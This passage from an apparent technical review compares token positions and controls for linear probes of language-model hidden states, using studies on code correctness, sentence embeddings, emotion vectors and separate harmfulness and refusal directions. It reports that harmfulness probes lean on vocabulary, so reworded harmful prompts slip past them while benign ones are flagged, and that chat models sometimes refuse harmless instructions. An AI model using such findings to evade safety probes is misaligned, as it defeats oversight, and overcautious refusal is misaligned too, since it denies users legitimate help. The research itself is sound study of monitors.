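The theory suggests that the last token should be more informative when the prompt asks about the concept. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with computer code. They took the direction between correct and incorrect programs and used it to pick a correct program from four candidates. Guessing would succeed about 25% of the time. They read either the last token or the average over the response. Some prompts contained only the task and the program, while others used the template of Zou and colleagues and ended with "The amount of correctness in the code is".

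On BigCodeBench, whose tasks involve outside software libraries, the average did far better than the last token when the prompts didn't contain the question. Across four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the average picked a correct program 71% to 77% of the time, compared with 48% to 54% for the last token. When both the fitting and the test prompts contained the question, the gap closed, with the last token rising to between 63% and 69% and the average falling to between 65% and 67%. The best result still came from the average without the question.

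HumanEval, a set of short self-contained problems, gave the opposite result. Without the question, the last token reached 65% to 75% accuracy and the average reached 50% to 64%. Adding the question lowered the last token's accuracy from 74.5% to 61.3% in Qwen-2.5-Coder and from 64.6% to 39.4% in Mistral. With the question, the last token did slightly worse than the average in both models.

Ribeiro and colleagues don't identify a cause. One possible explanation is that the model can't judge the program well, so ending the prompt with a question about it may add an unreliable answer to the last token's hidden state. Without the question, the last token might retain more general information about the program, which a probe could use. Pooling the two benchmarks hid the effect of position. Position alone explained 20% of the variation in accuracy on BigCodeBench but less than 1% on both benchmarks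 combined, because its effects on the two cancelled out.

The same question also has to be used when fitting and testing the direction. On BigCodeBench, a last-token direction fitted with the question scored 63% to 69% on prompts that included the question, but only 37% to 55% on prompts without it. A direction learned from prompts with the question may therefore fail on ordinary conversations.

### Asking for the meaning in one word

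Researchers who build text embeddings face the same choice of position. A text embedding is a single vector for a whole text, built so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. Researchers often test embeddings on pairs of sentences that people have rated for similarity from 0 to 5. The score is 100 times the rank correlation between those ratings and the cosine similarities of the paired vectors.

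Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Sentence Embeddings with Large Language Models*, obtained good embeddings from the last token of a decoder without any further training. Their method, PromptEOL, puts the sentence into this template and reads the final layer at the last token:

```
This sentence: "She was thrilled by the news." means in one word: "
```

The opening quotation mark matters. It makes a content word the natural next token, where the model might otherwise have predicted punctuation.

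Jiang and colleagues compared three methods in OPT models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters: averaging over the tokens, using a prompt ending in "means", and using the full one-word prompt. The shorter prompt beat averaging at every size, but OPT still didn't outperform BERT, a much smaller encoder. With "in one word" added, OPT matched or beat BERT.

For example, when the prompt asked for one word to describe the sentence "A jockey riding a horse.", the word whose vector had the largest dot product with the last token's state was "Equestrian". The one-word request meant that the next token had to express the sentence's meaning. Without it, the top word was one like "The", because the model was preparing to write a longer explanation. The theory predicts this weakness for answers that begin with an uninformative token.

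Jiang and colleagues gave BERT the template "This sentence: [text] means [MASK]." and read its state at [MASK], the blank it has to fill in. Removing the final full stop lowered the score from 73.4 to 33.9. They argue that the full stop implicitly restricts BERT to a one-word answer. *Simple Techniques for Enhancing Sentence Embeddings in Generative Language Models* (2024) disputes this as a general rule for BERT, after trying templates with two blanks and with other punctuation marks. A simpler explanation may be that, without the full stop, BERT predicts one for the blank, so its state there describes punctuation.

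Across seven similarity tests, OPT with the one-word prompt averaged between 65.0 and 73.2, depending on model size. BERT scored 52.6 when the researchers averaged its tokens and 67.9 with a prompt. Adding one worked example to the start of the prompt raised the 66-billion-parameter OPT model's score from 68.8 to 78.2. Both OPT scores were taken at the last token, so the gain of more than 9 points came from the change in the prompt.

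This approach works for classification too. On SST-2, logistic regression on the final layer of the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model reached 95.1%, close to the 95.3% that Di Palma and colleagues got from Llama 3.1 8B by choosing the best layer for the last token. The experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but they suggest that the final layer can work well when the next word depends on the text's meaning.

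The template became popular. *Meta-Task Prompting Elicits Embeddings from Large Language Models* (2024) uses several prompts that each ask for one word from the viewpoint of a different task. *FrameEOL* (2025) adapts the method to semantic frames, the types of situation that words evoke, and *mEOL* (2026) extends it to images and vector graphics. These variants make sense because one general word can leave out what a researcher wants to measure. "Equestrian" captures what the jockey is doing, but not whether they are happy. The full hidden state contains more than its top word, but asking for one word about the feeling in the text should work better for measuring happiness.

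### Positions within generated text

A researcher can read the states of the tokens a model generates instead of those in its prompt. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) found that the average state across the generated tokens was more informative than the state of any one of them.

They gave Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions, each in the prompt "Imagine what it would look like to see" followed by the caption, and had it generate 128 tokens. The model never saw the images. A separate vision model, DINOv2, turned the images themselves into vectors. If u_i is the language model's vector for caption i and v_i is the vision model's vector for image i, then

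K_ij = u_i · u_j and L_ij = v_i · v_j

are two tables of similarities between all pairs of examples. Alignment measures how closely the tables agree. It is high when captions of similar-looking images have similar vectors in the language model.

The average over the generated tokens had an alignment of 0.410, higher than that of any individual token. Averages over the first, middle and last thirds of the output each did worse than mixtures of the three, which suggests that different parts of the output contain different information about the scene. The same held when the reference was written solutions to mathematics and science problems, or the physical structures of proteins.

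Averaging over prompt tokens brought no such gain. The prompt mean had an alignment of 0.184, about the same as that of the best single tokens near the end of the prompt. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the causal mask, which leaves early prompt tokens with little information to add to the average. Every generated token, by contrast, can attend to the whole prompt.

The difference between 0.410 and 0.184 probably overstates the advantage of generated text, because Wang and colleagues used the final layer by default. They found that prompt tokens aligned best at intermediate layers, while generated tokens did well in late ones. Alignment measures the arrangement of a whole set of examples in the model, so a better score doesn't guarantee a more accurate probe for happiness. Generating 128 tokens also takes much more computation than reading a prompt once.

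A token can carry information about content it doesn't name. When Wang and colleagues inserted the phrase "Let me recall what I know" at the start of an answer, alignment rose sharply during those words, before the model had written anything about the scene. Fixed tokens at the end of a chat prompt could be informative for the same reason.

Errors in the output can make an average less informative. Given a caption about the Poolbeg power station in Dublin, another model, OLMo3, wrote that the station was near Toronto. When Qwen3 processed text written by OLMo3, alignment at first improved as the average included more tokens, then got worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that the later tokens conflicted with Qwen3's representations of the captions.

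If the concept describes the reply rather than the user's text, the best position depends on where the concept shows up. Von Rütte and colleagues note that compliance with a request is clearest at the start of a reply, in openings such as "Sorry, I cannot". They trained probes on the first 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tokens of replies, treating each token as a separate example. Logistic regression with 16 tokens did best on average. Using more tokens made little difference to directions from class averages and made PCA worse, perhaps because differences between tokens added variation unrelated to the concept.

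When a model reasons before it answers, the position just before the answer corresponds to the last prompt token. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) probed this position in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*. They described accidents and conflicts to five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, let them reason step by step, and had them rate a person's responsibility or blame as "no", "low", "medium" or "high". They applied linear probes to the state that predicts this rating to try to determine whether, for example, the person had acted intentionally or had a duty to prevent the harm.

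In Llama-3.1-8B and the two Qwen3 models, probe accuracy for intention and duty approached 90%, where chance was 50%. It usually rose from the early to the middle layers and stayed high afterwards. For the scenarios built from templates, Yu and colleagues tested each type with probes trained on the other types, so the probes couldn't succeed by memorising a storyline. At most layers in these three models, the probes also beat a classifier based on the scenario's words.

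However, the position just before the judgement has access to more than the scenario. By then the model may have written "she did this on purpose" in its reasoning, and attention can copy that conclusion forward. High accuracy there therefore doesn't mean that the same information was readable at the end of the prompt.

### Which position suits which task

Asking a question after the text favours the last token, because the question can't change the text's states or their average. A question before the text could also help an average. The HumanEval results show that asking can also hurt. A question seems most likely to help when the model can answer it well and the answer starts with an informative word.

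When the prompt contains no question, the mean over all tokens is a better starting point than the last token for a concept that runs through a whole text. Suppose a text has 100 tokens and each token's score contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. If happiness raises every score by 0.5, the signal at any one token is half the size of the noise. Averaging leaves the signal at 0.5 and reduces the noise to 1/√100 = 0.1, so the signal is now five times the noise.

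The mean can miss a concept confined to a few words, such as one threat in a long message. If one token's score rises by 6 in a 100-token message and the others don't change, the average rises by 0.06, less than the noise of 0.1. The highest token score would catch this case, since the largest of 100 noise values is typically about 2.5. But the largest noise value grows with length, to about 3.2 for 1,000 tokens, so a threshold that works for short texts will cause more false alarms on long ones. An attention probe can learn to give more weight to the relevant words if it has enough labelled examples.

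Length affects the last token differently. Attention can easily carry information from the important words to the last token in a short text, but details can get lost in a long one, as in the experiments of Barbero and colleagues. The IMDB film reviews fit this pattern. The longest were about twice as long as the longest texts in the other datasets, and IMDB had the largest gap between the last token and the alternatives among the three review datasets. The Emotion dataset had an even larger gap despite its short texts, so length can't be the only factor.

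Researchers also need to choose position and layer together, because the last token tends to be most informative at a later layer than an average is. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend selecting the position on validation data for each model and task. Running the model once produces the states at every prompt position, so comparing the last token with a mean requires little more than training a second probe.

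## Words that carry the concept

A probe for happiness can score well just by recognising words such as "thrilled", as the first-layer result on the Emotion dataset suggested. Such a probe works on texts like its training data, but fails when a text expresses happiness without those words or uses them without expressing happiness.

### Word, meaning and amount

A probe's score on texts such as "I am thrilled", "I am not thrilled" and "She finally walked again" could reflect the identity of a word, its meaning in context, or the amount of happiness in the whole text.

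| Text | Contains "thrilled" | Meaning of "thrilled" in context | Happiness of the whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am thrilled | yes | happy | high |
| I am not thrilled | yes | not happy | low |
| She finally walked again | no | none | high |

The last two columns can also differ. In "I am thrilled for her, but I cry every night", "thrilled" keeps its usual meaning although the text as a whole is sad.

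If most happy texts in the training set resemble "I am thrilled", all three signals predict the same labels, and you can't tell from a high score which one the probe uses. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) describes this problem for anger, where a probe that separates "I am absolutely furious about this" from a neutral sentence may have detected anger or only the word "furious".

### How long word identity lasts

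Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, measured how well each layer preserves the identity of words. They trained a probe at every layer to recover the input token from the hidden state at its position. The probe computes

z = W · h(l, t) + b

and guesses the token whose embedding points in the direction closest to z. They tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, with and without instruction tuning, and two models trained to produce text embeddings.

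Token identity was easy to recover in the earliest layers and hardest to recover around the middle. Accuracy rose partway back in later layers, then fell again near the output. The middle layers may still encode the token's identity, since a linear map back to the original embeddings can miss information in another form.

This probe recovers only the token at its own position. At the end of a chat prompt, it would recover a formatting marker regardless of what the user wrote. To see how words affect the representation of a whole text, Rizwan and colleagues used sets of three sentences. In one set, the first sentence describes a motorcycle parked in a building, the second rephrases it, and the third keeps nearly all of the first's wording but puts the motorcycle outside.

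A layer passes if the two sentences with the same meaning are closer to each other than either is to the third. Shared words caused failures at every depth, most often around the middle layers. Even the embedding models, which are trained to match sentences by meaning, did poorly when only an attribute or a relation changed.

Averages generally passed more often than the last token, most clearly on a dataset of unfinished factual statements. The wording of those statements may have put the last token at a disadvantage. In one example, the original and the misleading statement both end in "originally from", while the paraphrase ends in "native to", so the two texts that should be far apart have the same last token.

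Rizwan and colleagues also found that performance on many tasks involving meaning dipped at 40% to 60% of the model's depth, close to where Skean and colleagues had found the best layers. The studies used different models, and neither result can safely replace a sweep on the model of interest.

### One event told in different ways

Happy and unhappy texts usually describe different events, so a sentiment probe might partly detect the topic. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) removed this difference by describing each event twice, once with a good outcome and once with a bad one. In one pair, a restaurant changes a reservation time and tells its guests either clearly or confusingly. GPT-4o wrote eight versions of each pair, four in different tones, such as formal and casual, and four for different audiences, such as specialists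 and children. The 221 events gave 221 × 8 × 2 = 3,536 texts.

For event s and style u, the change in sentiment is the difference between the two hidden states:

Δ(s, u) = h(positive version) − h(negative version)

The researchers averaged these differences over 155 events to get a shared sentiment direction, then tested it on 33 new events. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the average difference for the new events pointed almost the same way as the shared direction, with a median cosine similarity of 0.953 to 0.975. But that direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of a typical individual difference.

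Both results can be true because averaging cancels whatever varies between pairs. Suppose each difference has a component of length 1 along the shared direction and an unrelated component of length 2. The shared part is 1 / (1 + 4) = 20% of the squared length. Averaging 132 such differences (33 events in four tones) shrinks the unrelated part to about 2 / √132 ≈ 0.17 and raises the cosine similarity with the shared direction to about 0.99.

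After removing the shared direction, Du and colleagues could still identify the tone of a pair from the remainder. They did better than with shuffled labels by 33 to 36 percentage points at the last token and by 11 to 22 points for averages. The last-token state therefore reflects how a text expresses its sentiment as well as whether that sentiment is positive.

A single direction can still be a good classifier, even though it doesn't fully describe how the state changes, because a probe needs only a consistent shift that is larger than the other variation along that direction. The experiment also controls the event more tightly than the vocabulary. A negative version may contain "confusing" where its positive partner doesn't, so a word detector could still tell the two versions apart.

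### Counting words

The simplest check for a word detector is to train one deliberately. A bag-of-words classifier ignores word order and gives a text the score

score = b + Σ_w c_w n_w

where n_w is the number of times word w occurs and c_w is its learned weight. If "thrilled" has a weight of 2 and "not" has a weight of −3, "I am not thrilled" correctly gets a negative score. But if "sad" has a weight of −2, "I am not sad" gets −5, which is worse than "I am sad". Counting pairs of words can fix this, provided that "not sad" occurs in the training texts.

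Counting words often separates harmful from harmless prompts nearly as well as probing the model. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *False Sense of Security* that probes at the last token of the final layer exceeded 98% accuracy on this task. Classifiers that only counted words or short phrases reached 84% to 100%, and usually more than 95%. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a similar baseline reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxic texts and jailbreaks. It did less well on sentiment, where phrases such as "not bad" reverse the meaning of a word.

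A probe can score about as well as a bag-of-words classifier without using the same words, so researchers need to test it on texts where word counts give the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) does this for probes that classify requests by the capabilities they require. On ordinary requests, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored 94.0% and a bag-of-words classifier scored 83.3%. On 220 requests with misleading wording, they scored 60.5% and 38.6%. The probe must have used more than the words alone, but its 33.5-point drop suggests that it relied on them too.

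The baseline must be tested on the same held-out cases as the probe. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) probes the last token of statements about mathematical structures to predict whether the statements are true. When the training data excluded the structure being tested, the probes reached an AUROC of about 0.85 in a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.98 in a 32-billion-parameter one. Word counts scored 0.20, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so words associated with truth for the other structures were misleading for the new one.

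### High scores before any training

Another useful control is an untrained model with the same architecture but random weights. It can't have learned what harm is, but it still gives each token its own embedding. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a linear probe can separate them.

Suppose that a text's state is simply the average of its embeddings, and let f(w) be the share of its tokens that are w. Subtracting the average harmless state from the average harmful one gives the direction

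v = Σ_w [ f_harmful(w) − f_harmless(w) ] e_w

where e_w is the embedding of w. Since the embeddings are nearly perpendicular, a new text scores approximately

h · v ≈ Σ_w f(w) [ f_harmful(w) − f_harmless(w) ] ‖e_w‖²

This is a word-frequency classifier. It needs no understanding of any word.

Researchers saw this effect when they tracked harmfulness directions across 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, an open language model. They compared harmful prompts in seven categories, such as violence and financial crime, with ordinary instructions from a different dataset. Even at initialisation, the directions separated the two sets with an AUROC of around 0.9.

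They then had a language model rewrite the test prompts with different vocabulary but the same meaning. AUROC at early checkpoints fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some categories, but for violence and privacy it stayed near its maximum even at initialisation, so the rewriting must have left other clues, such as sentence structure or remaining words. After full training, the directions also worked well on the reworded prompts, so the trained model provided information beyond the original vocabulary.

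Matching the two classes more closely removed more of the clues. Wang and colleagues had made harmless versions of harmful prompts by changing the dangerous words and keeping the sentence structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". When the OLMo researchers tested their directions on such pairs, the untrained model scored near chance, and AUROC generally rose with training. When the harmless versions also had a different sentence structure, scores were again high early in training.

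Wang and colleagues' probes labelled 63% to 92% of these altered prompts as harmful, although they were harmless. After GPT-4o rephrased the same content, the probes correctly labelled 83% to 100% of the prompts as harmless. The probes had evidently learned the form of the harmful prompts as well as their vocabulary. Some of the altered prompts are odd English, which may have made them harder to classify, but the probes also mislabelled as harmful 40% to 80% of natural, harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process".

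The language models could do better than their probes. When asked directly whether prompts were safe, they answered correctly at least 96% of the time on the original datasets. The probes' training data offered an easier way to separate the classes, so the probes could fit it without relying much on the models' own judgement of harm.

### Random labels for words

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a control that measures how easily a probe can memorise a label for each word. Their main task was to predict a word's part of speech, with 45 possible labels. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every context, so "thrilled" might always be label 7. A probe can only learn this task by identifying each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the main task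 minus the accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The neural network was just 0.1 points more accurate on the real task, but it was much more able to memorise.

Control tasks can also change a comparison between layers. Hewitt and Liang tested ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers, and an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors:

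| Hidden states | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The probe is most accurate at the first layer, and at the second it is barely more accurate than on an untrained network. But word identity is harder to recover from the second layer, so the probe there probably relies more on what the model has computed from context.

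A control score depends on the model's states as well as the probe, because the probe can only learn a word's random label if the state identifies the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that random labels isolate the probe's own contribution. Selectivity is therefore best for comparing probes and layers, and doesn't purely measure how much of the real task the model has solved.

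When the labels of whole texts were shuffled in the OLMo experiments, the resulting directions had an average AUROC of 0.51 over 20 runs. This doesn't rule out a word detector, because shuffling also breaks the link between "thrilled" and happiness. A useful control has to preserve the suspected shortcut. For example, probes might exploit a state's position in a chain of reasoning, so one control in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives all states at the same position the same random label. For happiness, a researcher could divide emotion words into two random groups and train a probe to tell which group a text's words come from.

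### Datasets built around one concept

Researchers can also remove the words that name the concept from the texts. For *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) wrote 96 short scenes that evoke emotions through events alone, such as "She finally walked again", and paired them with neutral scenes. In six Llama and Gemma models, probes separated emotional from neutral scenes perfectly (AUROC 1.000). Telling eight emotions apart was harder, with an AUROC 1% to 7% lower than on texts with emotion words. The drop was smaller in larger models.

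The probes therefore didn't need words such as "devastated", but they may still have used other vocabulary. In one scene from Keeman's later, larger dataset, AIPsy-Affect, a father finds that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. In the neutral version, the fund has grown by four percent. The emotional version includes "Zero balance" and "withdrawal", which suggest trouble without naming a feeling. Emotional and neutral scenes also scored differently on a standard list of positive and negative words, partly because of words such as "death" and "died". A bag-of-words classifier trained on the scenes would be a stricter baseline than a fixed list.

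Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, used matched sentences to isolate ambition, envy, democracy and investigation. They took sentences from old books as templates and had GPT-4o write two new versions of each, one with the concept and one without. A separate classifier checked the labels, and the researchers kept only pairs with opposite labels. In one pair, the sentence expressing ambition is "I aim to reach a million followers this year", and the sentence without it is "I need the followers to see this".

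Even with this design, the words themselves gave strong clues. In Llama-3-8B, a probe on the average of the raw embeddings detected ambition with 87% accuracy. A last-token probe reached 91% to 92% in the middle and final layers. It beat guessing by more than 40 points, but it beat the embedding probe by only 4 or 5. Randomising the labels reduced accuracy to about 50%, but this control again doesn't measure how much of the accuracy came from vocabulary.

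### When the first layers score best

These controls help interpret a sweep that peaks at the embeddings or the first layer. A linear probe on averaged embeddings gives every word a fixed score and averages the scores, so it is a bag-of-words classifier. If no later layer improves on it, the dataset probably doesn't test anything beyond vocabulary, but the later layers may still contain the concept.

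The last token's embedding depends only on which token it is. Accordingly, Abdelwahab and colleagues found accuracy close to 50% there. Clearly higher accuracy would mean that the endings differ between classes, for example because more of the harmful texts end in a question mark.

After one layer, the last token holds a weighted mixture of the preceding words, which can be enough for a probe to detect particular words. Wang and colleagues' first-layer probes scored 94% to 98% on prompts like those in training, but recognised only 23% to 33% of the harmful prompts in a new collection. Probes on middle layers recognised 32% to 46%. The choice of layer hardly affected results on the familiar prompts. It mattered more on the new ones, although no layer did well on them.

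Keeman's probes for emotional scenes also reached their ceiling in early layers. Keeman interprets this as early detection of emotional significance, but the probes could instead be responding to individual words in the scenes. Testing probes at each layer on texts where vocabulary and emotion disagree could help separate these explanations. On a balanced set of sentences such as "I am not thrilled" and "I am not sad", a probe that detects only words would score below chance, and the layer where accuracy rises above chance would indicate where context starts to matter.

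### Reading at the word itself

The word that carries a concept is a good place to read the model's state for finding what that word means, if the relevant context comes before it. In "I am not thrilled", the state at "thrilled" can include the effect of "not". *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found a direction that separates phrases with and without "not" at the last token of the phrase, starting in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B. This finding doesn't establish whether an emotion probe responds to that information.

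The state at a concept word can be misleading when later context changes the meaning. In "I was thrilled until I read the contract", the causal mask prevents the state at "thrilled" from including anything about the contract. Word order makes this more common in some languages. In German, for example, "That doesn't thrill me" is "Das begeistert mich nicht", with the negation at the end. A later token has to combine the word with this context, and models sometimes store sentiment at punctuation.

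Another solution is to give the model the text twice and read the second copy, where even the early words can attend to the whole first copy. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) tested this with sentences that start the same way but end differently. In the second copy, the average state of the shared words depended on how the sentence ended.

No single word in "She finally walked again" carries the concept, so the probe needs a later position or an average. But the last token of a long text may not represent the whole text. Abdelwahab and colleagues applied their probes word by word to stories of 32 sentences, only two of which contained the concept. The average score rose above 0.5 in those two sentences and fell below it afterwards, so a reading at the end of the story would tend to miss the concept. A running average of the hidden states was no better, because the other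 sentences diluted the signal. To measure how much of a concept a long text contains, it may be better to score each sentence at its own last token and then combine the scores.

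## Whether the last token reflects the text or the coming reply

In a chat, the last prompt token comes after the user's whole message and just before the reply, so a score read there could reflect either one. The two can differ, as when a user writes cheerfully about taking a dangerous dose of a painkiller and a sensible reply would be worried.

Zou and colleagues' happiness prompt couldn't show whether the last token reflects the text or the coming reply, because the reply was supposed to state how much happiness the text contained. Telling the two apart requires prompts in which the text and the reply would score differently on the concept. Researchers have tried this for emotions and for harmfulness, and in both cases the state at the last prompt token followed the reply more closely than the text.

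### Emotion vectors made from stories

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They first had the model write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions. It wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, or 205,200 in total. They told it not to use the emotion's name or direct synonyms, so a story about desperation had to convey it through events, behaviour and dialogue.

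The researchers then ran the stories through the model and averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each story, starting with the 50th. By that point, the emotion should be apparent, whereas earlier tokens would probably have diluted the average. If m_e is the average state for emotion e at some layer, the emotion's vector is

v_e = m_e − (m_1 + m_2 + … + m_171) / 171

The subtraction removes whatever the stories share regardless of emotion. To reduce other influences, the researchers also ran emotionally neutral dialogues through the model, found the directions that accounted for half of the variation in the model's states, and removed them from every vector. The main findings were the same without this step.

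Most of the results come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Sofroniew and colleagues chose this depth because the layers around it seemed to represent, in abstract form, the emotion that influences the words the model is about to write. The similarities between emotions were much the same from the early-middle layers to the late ones, so they weren't a reason to choose one of these layers over another.

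The vectors come from averages over many tokens in stories that contain no question, so the way they were made doesn't tie them to a reply. But the layer was chosen for its relation to upcoming words, so a score there at the last prompt token will tend to describe what the model writes next.

### How one changed word affects early and late layers

The evidence for that choice comes from prompts where a small change in wording changes the emotion. Each prompt has the user's message after "Human:" and ends with "Assistant:", so the last prompt token is always a colon.

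In one prompt, a user says that a ten-year marriage has been going "really good" or "really hard" lately, then describes the same anniversary party in either case. In another, a user feels great after taking 1,000 or 8,000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol and asks for help getting more. In a third, the user feels or does not feel some emotion. The last set has 16 scenarios, each about two people with different emotions and followed by a sentence that refers back to both people.

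| Change | Vector | Early layers, within the message | Late layers, within the message | At the colon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" or "hard" | happy | large difference at the changed word, almost none in the identical text after it | difference continues into the identical text | much higher after "good" |
| 1,000 or 8,000 mg | terrified | no clear difference at the changed digit | higher for 8,000 mg | higher for 8,000 mg, clearly so in late layers |
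| "feeling" or "not feeling" | the emotion named | high for both at the emotion word, but different by the end of the statement | near zero at the emotion word if negated | emotion and difference appear only in later layers |
| two people | each person's emotion | high at the emotion word, low at a later "her" | high at both | not part of this test |

The marriage prompts show how emotion affects the model's representation of words that don't express it. The description of the party contains the same tokens in both versions, so any difference there must have come from "good" or "hard" through attention. In late layers, the difference was largest at "throwing", in "We're throwing a big anniversary party", and continued at a lower level through the rest of the description. The difference at the colon may arise because the model is still representing the state of the marriage, or because it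 is about to write either congratulations or something more careful.

In the Tylenol prompts, the user claims to feel great at both doses, so a higher "terrified" score for the dangerous dose can't reflect the mood the user expresses. At the changed digit, the state can't yet reflect the danger, because the name of the drug comes later. The score already rises within the user's message, which suggests that part of it is the model's assessment of the situation. The difference between the doses then peaks at the colon, where the frightening dose calls for a worried reply.

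In the negation test, early layers at the emotion word respond to the word whether or not "not" precedes it. At the token "now", which ends the statement, early layers already distinguish the negated version from the plain one. A probe for the user's feelings would therefore do better at the end of the statement than at the emotion word, unless it used a late layer.

In a message about two people with different emotions, the vector for one person's emotion becomes active again when a sentence refers back to that person, while the vector for the other's stays low. Averaging the emotion scores over the whole message would therefore mix the two people's emotions, and a single reading at the end could miss one of them.

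Sofroniew and colleagues also searched for a direction that tracks a speaker's emotion at every token, including tokens where the emotion makes no difference. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which speakers expressed, hid or didn't mention one of 15 emotions. On held-out dialogues, it was right 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But in a large collection of other documents, the passages it scored highest had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of its training dialogues. The model may still store a speaker's lasting emotion in a form that a linear probe misses.

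### From the user's message to the reply

Sofroniew and colleagues measured the vectors at the colon for 12 emotional messages, and the expected emotions stood out. For example, a message about a dog's death raised the "sad" score. But the "loving" score rose for all 12, including messages about a break-in and a colleague who stole credit for someone's work. That rise fits the sympathetic replies that Claude tends to write, but makes little sense as a description of the messages.

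To test this, the researchers wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion differs from the emotion expected in the reply. In one, the user has put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. In another, the user complains that the last answer was useless. All eight end with "What do you think?" The researchers compared the vectors' scores at the colon with those at the full stop that ends the user's statement. The "loving" score was considerably higher at the colon in every case.

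They then had the model write the first 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the emotion scores over those tokens. The scores at the colon correlated with the reply's scores at r = 0.87, and those at the full stop at r = 0.59. In a linear fit, the scores at the colon therefore account for about 76% of the variation in the reply's scores (0.87²), and those at the full stop for about 35% (0.59²).

Eight prompts are a small sample, and the correlation may be high partly because it appears to pool many emotions. If Claude's replies nearly always score high on "loving" and low on "hostile", the colon could match this general tone without predicting anything specific to a prompt. Subtracting each emotion's average over the eight prompts before computing the correlation would remove that effect. The colon is also right next to the reply, and neighbouring states often resemble each other.

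A third correlation, between the full stop and the colon, was only 0.11. Sofroniew and colleagues take this as a sign that the two positions hold different emotional content. But if all three correlations came from the same scores, the other two would require it to be at least

0.87 × 0.59 − √( (1 − 0.87²)(1 − 0.59²) ) ≈ 0.12

At this limit, the two positions together would predict the reply's scores perfectly, which is implausible. The correlations therefore probably cover different sets of emotions, and we can't combine them to work out how much each position contributes.

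Comparing the model before and after chat training supports the idea that the colon reflects the reply. Chat training raised the scores at the colon for emotions such as "reflective" and "gloomy" and lowered them for "playful" and "enthusiastic", with larger changes in later layers. The prompts and vectors were the same in both cases, so differences in the text can't explain the changes, although training may also have changed how the model interprets the text.

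The user's emotion may still be readable during the Assistant's turn, but along a different direction. Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which each speaker had a randomly chosen emotion, then made separate vectors for the current speaker's emotion and the other person's. The vectors for the current speaker were nearly the same whether the human or the Assistant was speaking, and were almost perpendicular to those for the other person. The vectors from the stories were closer to those for the current speaker, so a low "happy" score at the colon may only mean that the reply won't be happy.

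Even the vectors for the other person's emotion seem to include some of the current speaker's reaction. For example, the vector for the other person's anger was most similar to the current speaker's vectors for "sorry" and "guilty", with cosine similarities of about 0.35.

In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the story method with Gemma 2 27B, a model without chat training, and recovered the main relations between the 171 emotions. When one of the highest-scoring texts contained the emotion's name, the score peaked on that name only 6.1% of the time. Hollowell didn't repeat the tests at the colon, so the evidence about emotional replies still comes from one model.

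### Harmfulness before the chat markers and refusal after them

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole prompt. In a Llama 2 chat prompt, for instance, the last prompt token is part of the marker that closes the instruction. Both tokens can attend to every word of the instruction, so a difference between them must come from what the model computes at each position.

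Chat models refuse most harmful instructions and accept most harmless ones, which makes harmfulness and refusal hard to tell apart. Zhao and colleagues used these typical cases to define two clusters of hidden states. They then checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to:

| Mistake | At the last token of the instruction | At the last token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| accepted a harmful instruction | harmful and refused | harmless and accepted |
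| refused a harmless instruction | harmless and accepted | harmful and refused |

At the instruction's last token, the states grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, and a few tokens later they grouped by what the model was about to do. The researchers also checked neighbouring positions and found the grouping by harmfulness only at the instruction's last token, according to their forum post about the work, also titled *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*.

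The two positions also give different directions. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the average states for harmful and harmless instructions at the instruction's last token. The refusal direction separates refused instructions from accepted ones. Zhao and colleagues found that the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

To check what the directions represent, they asked the model whether an instruction could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. For harmless instructions, adding the harmfulness direction to the hidden states tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful instructions, adding the refusal direction pushed the correct "Certainly" towards "No". So the refusal direction seems to promote words that sound like a refusal, even when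 they give the wrong answer about harm.

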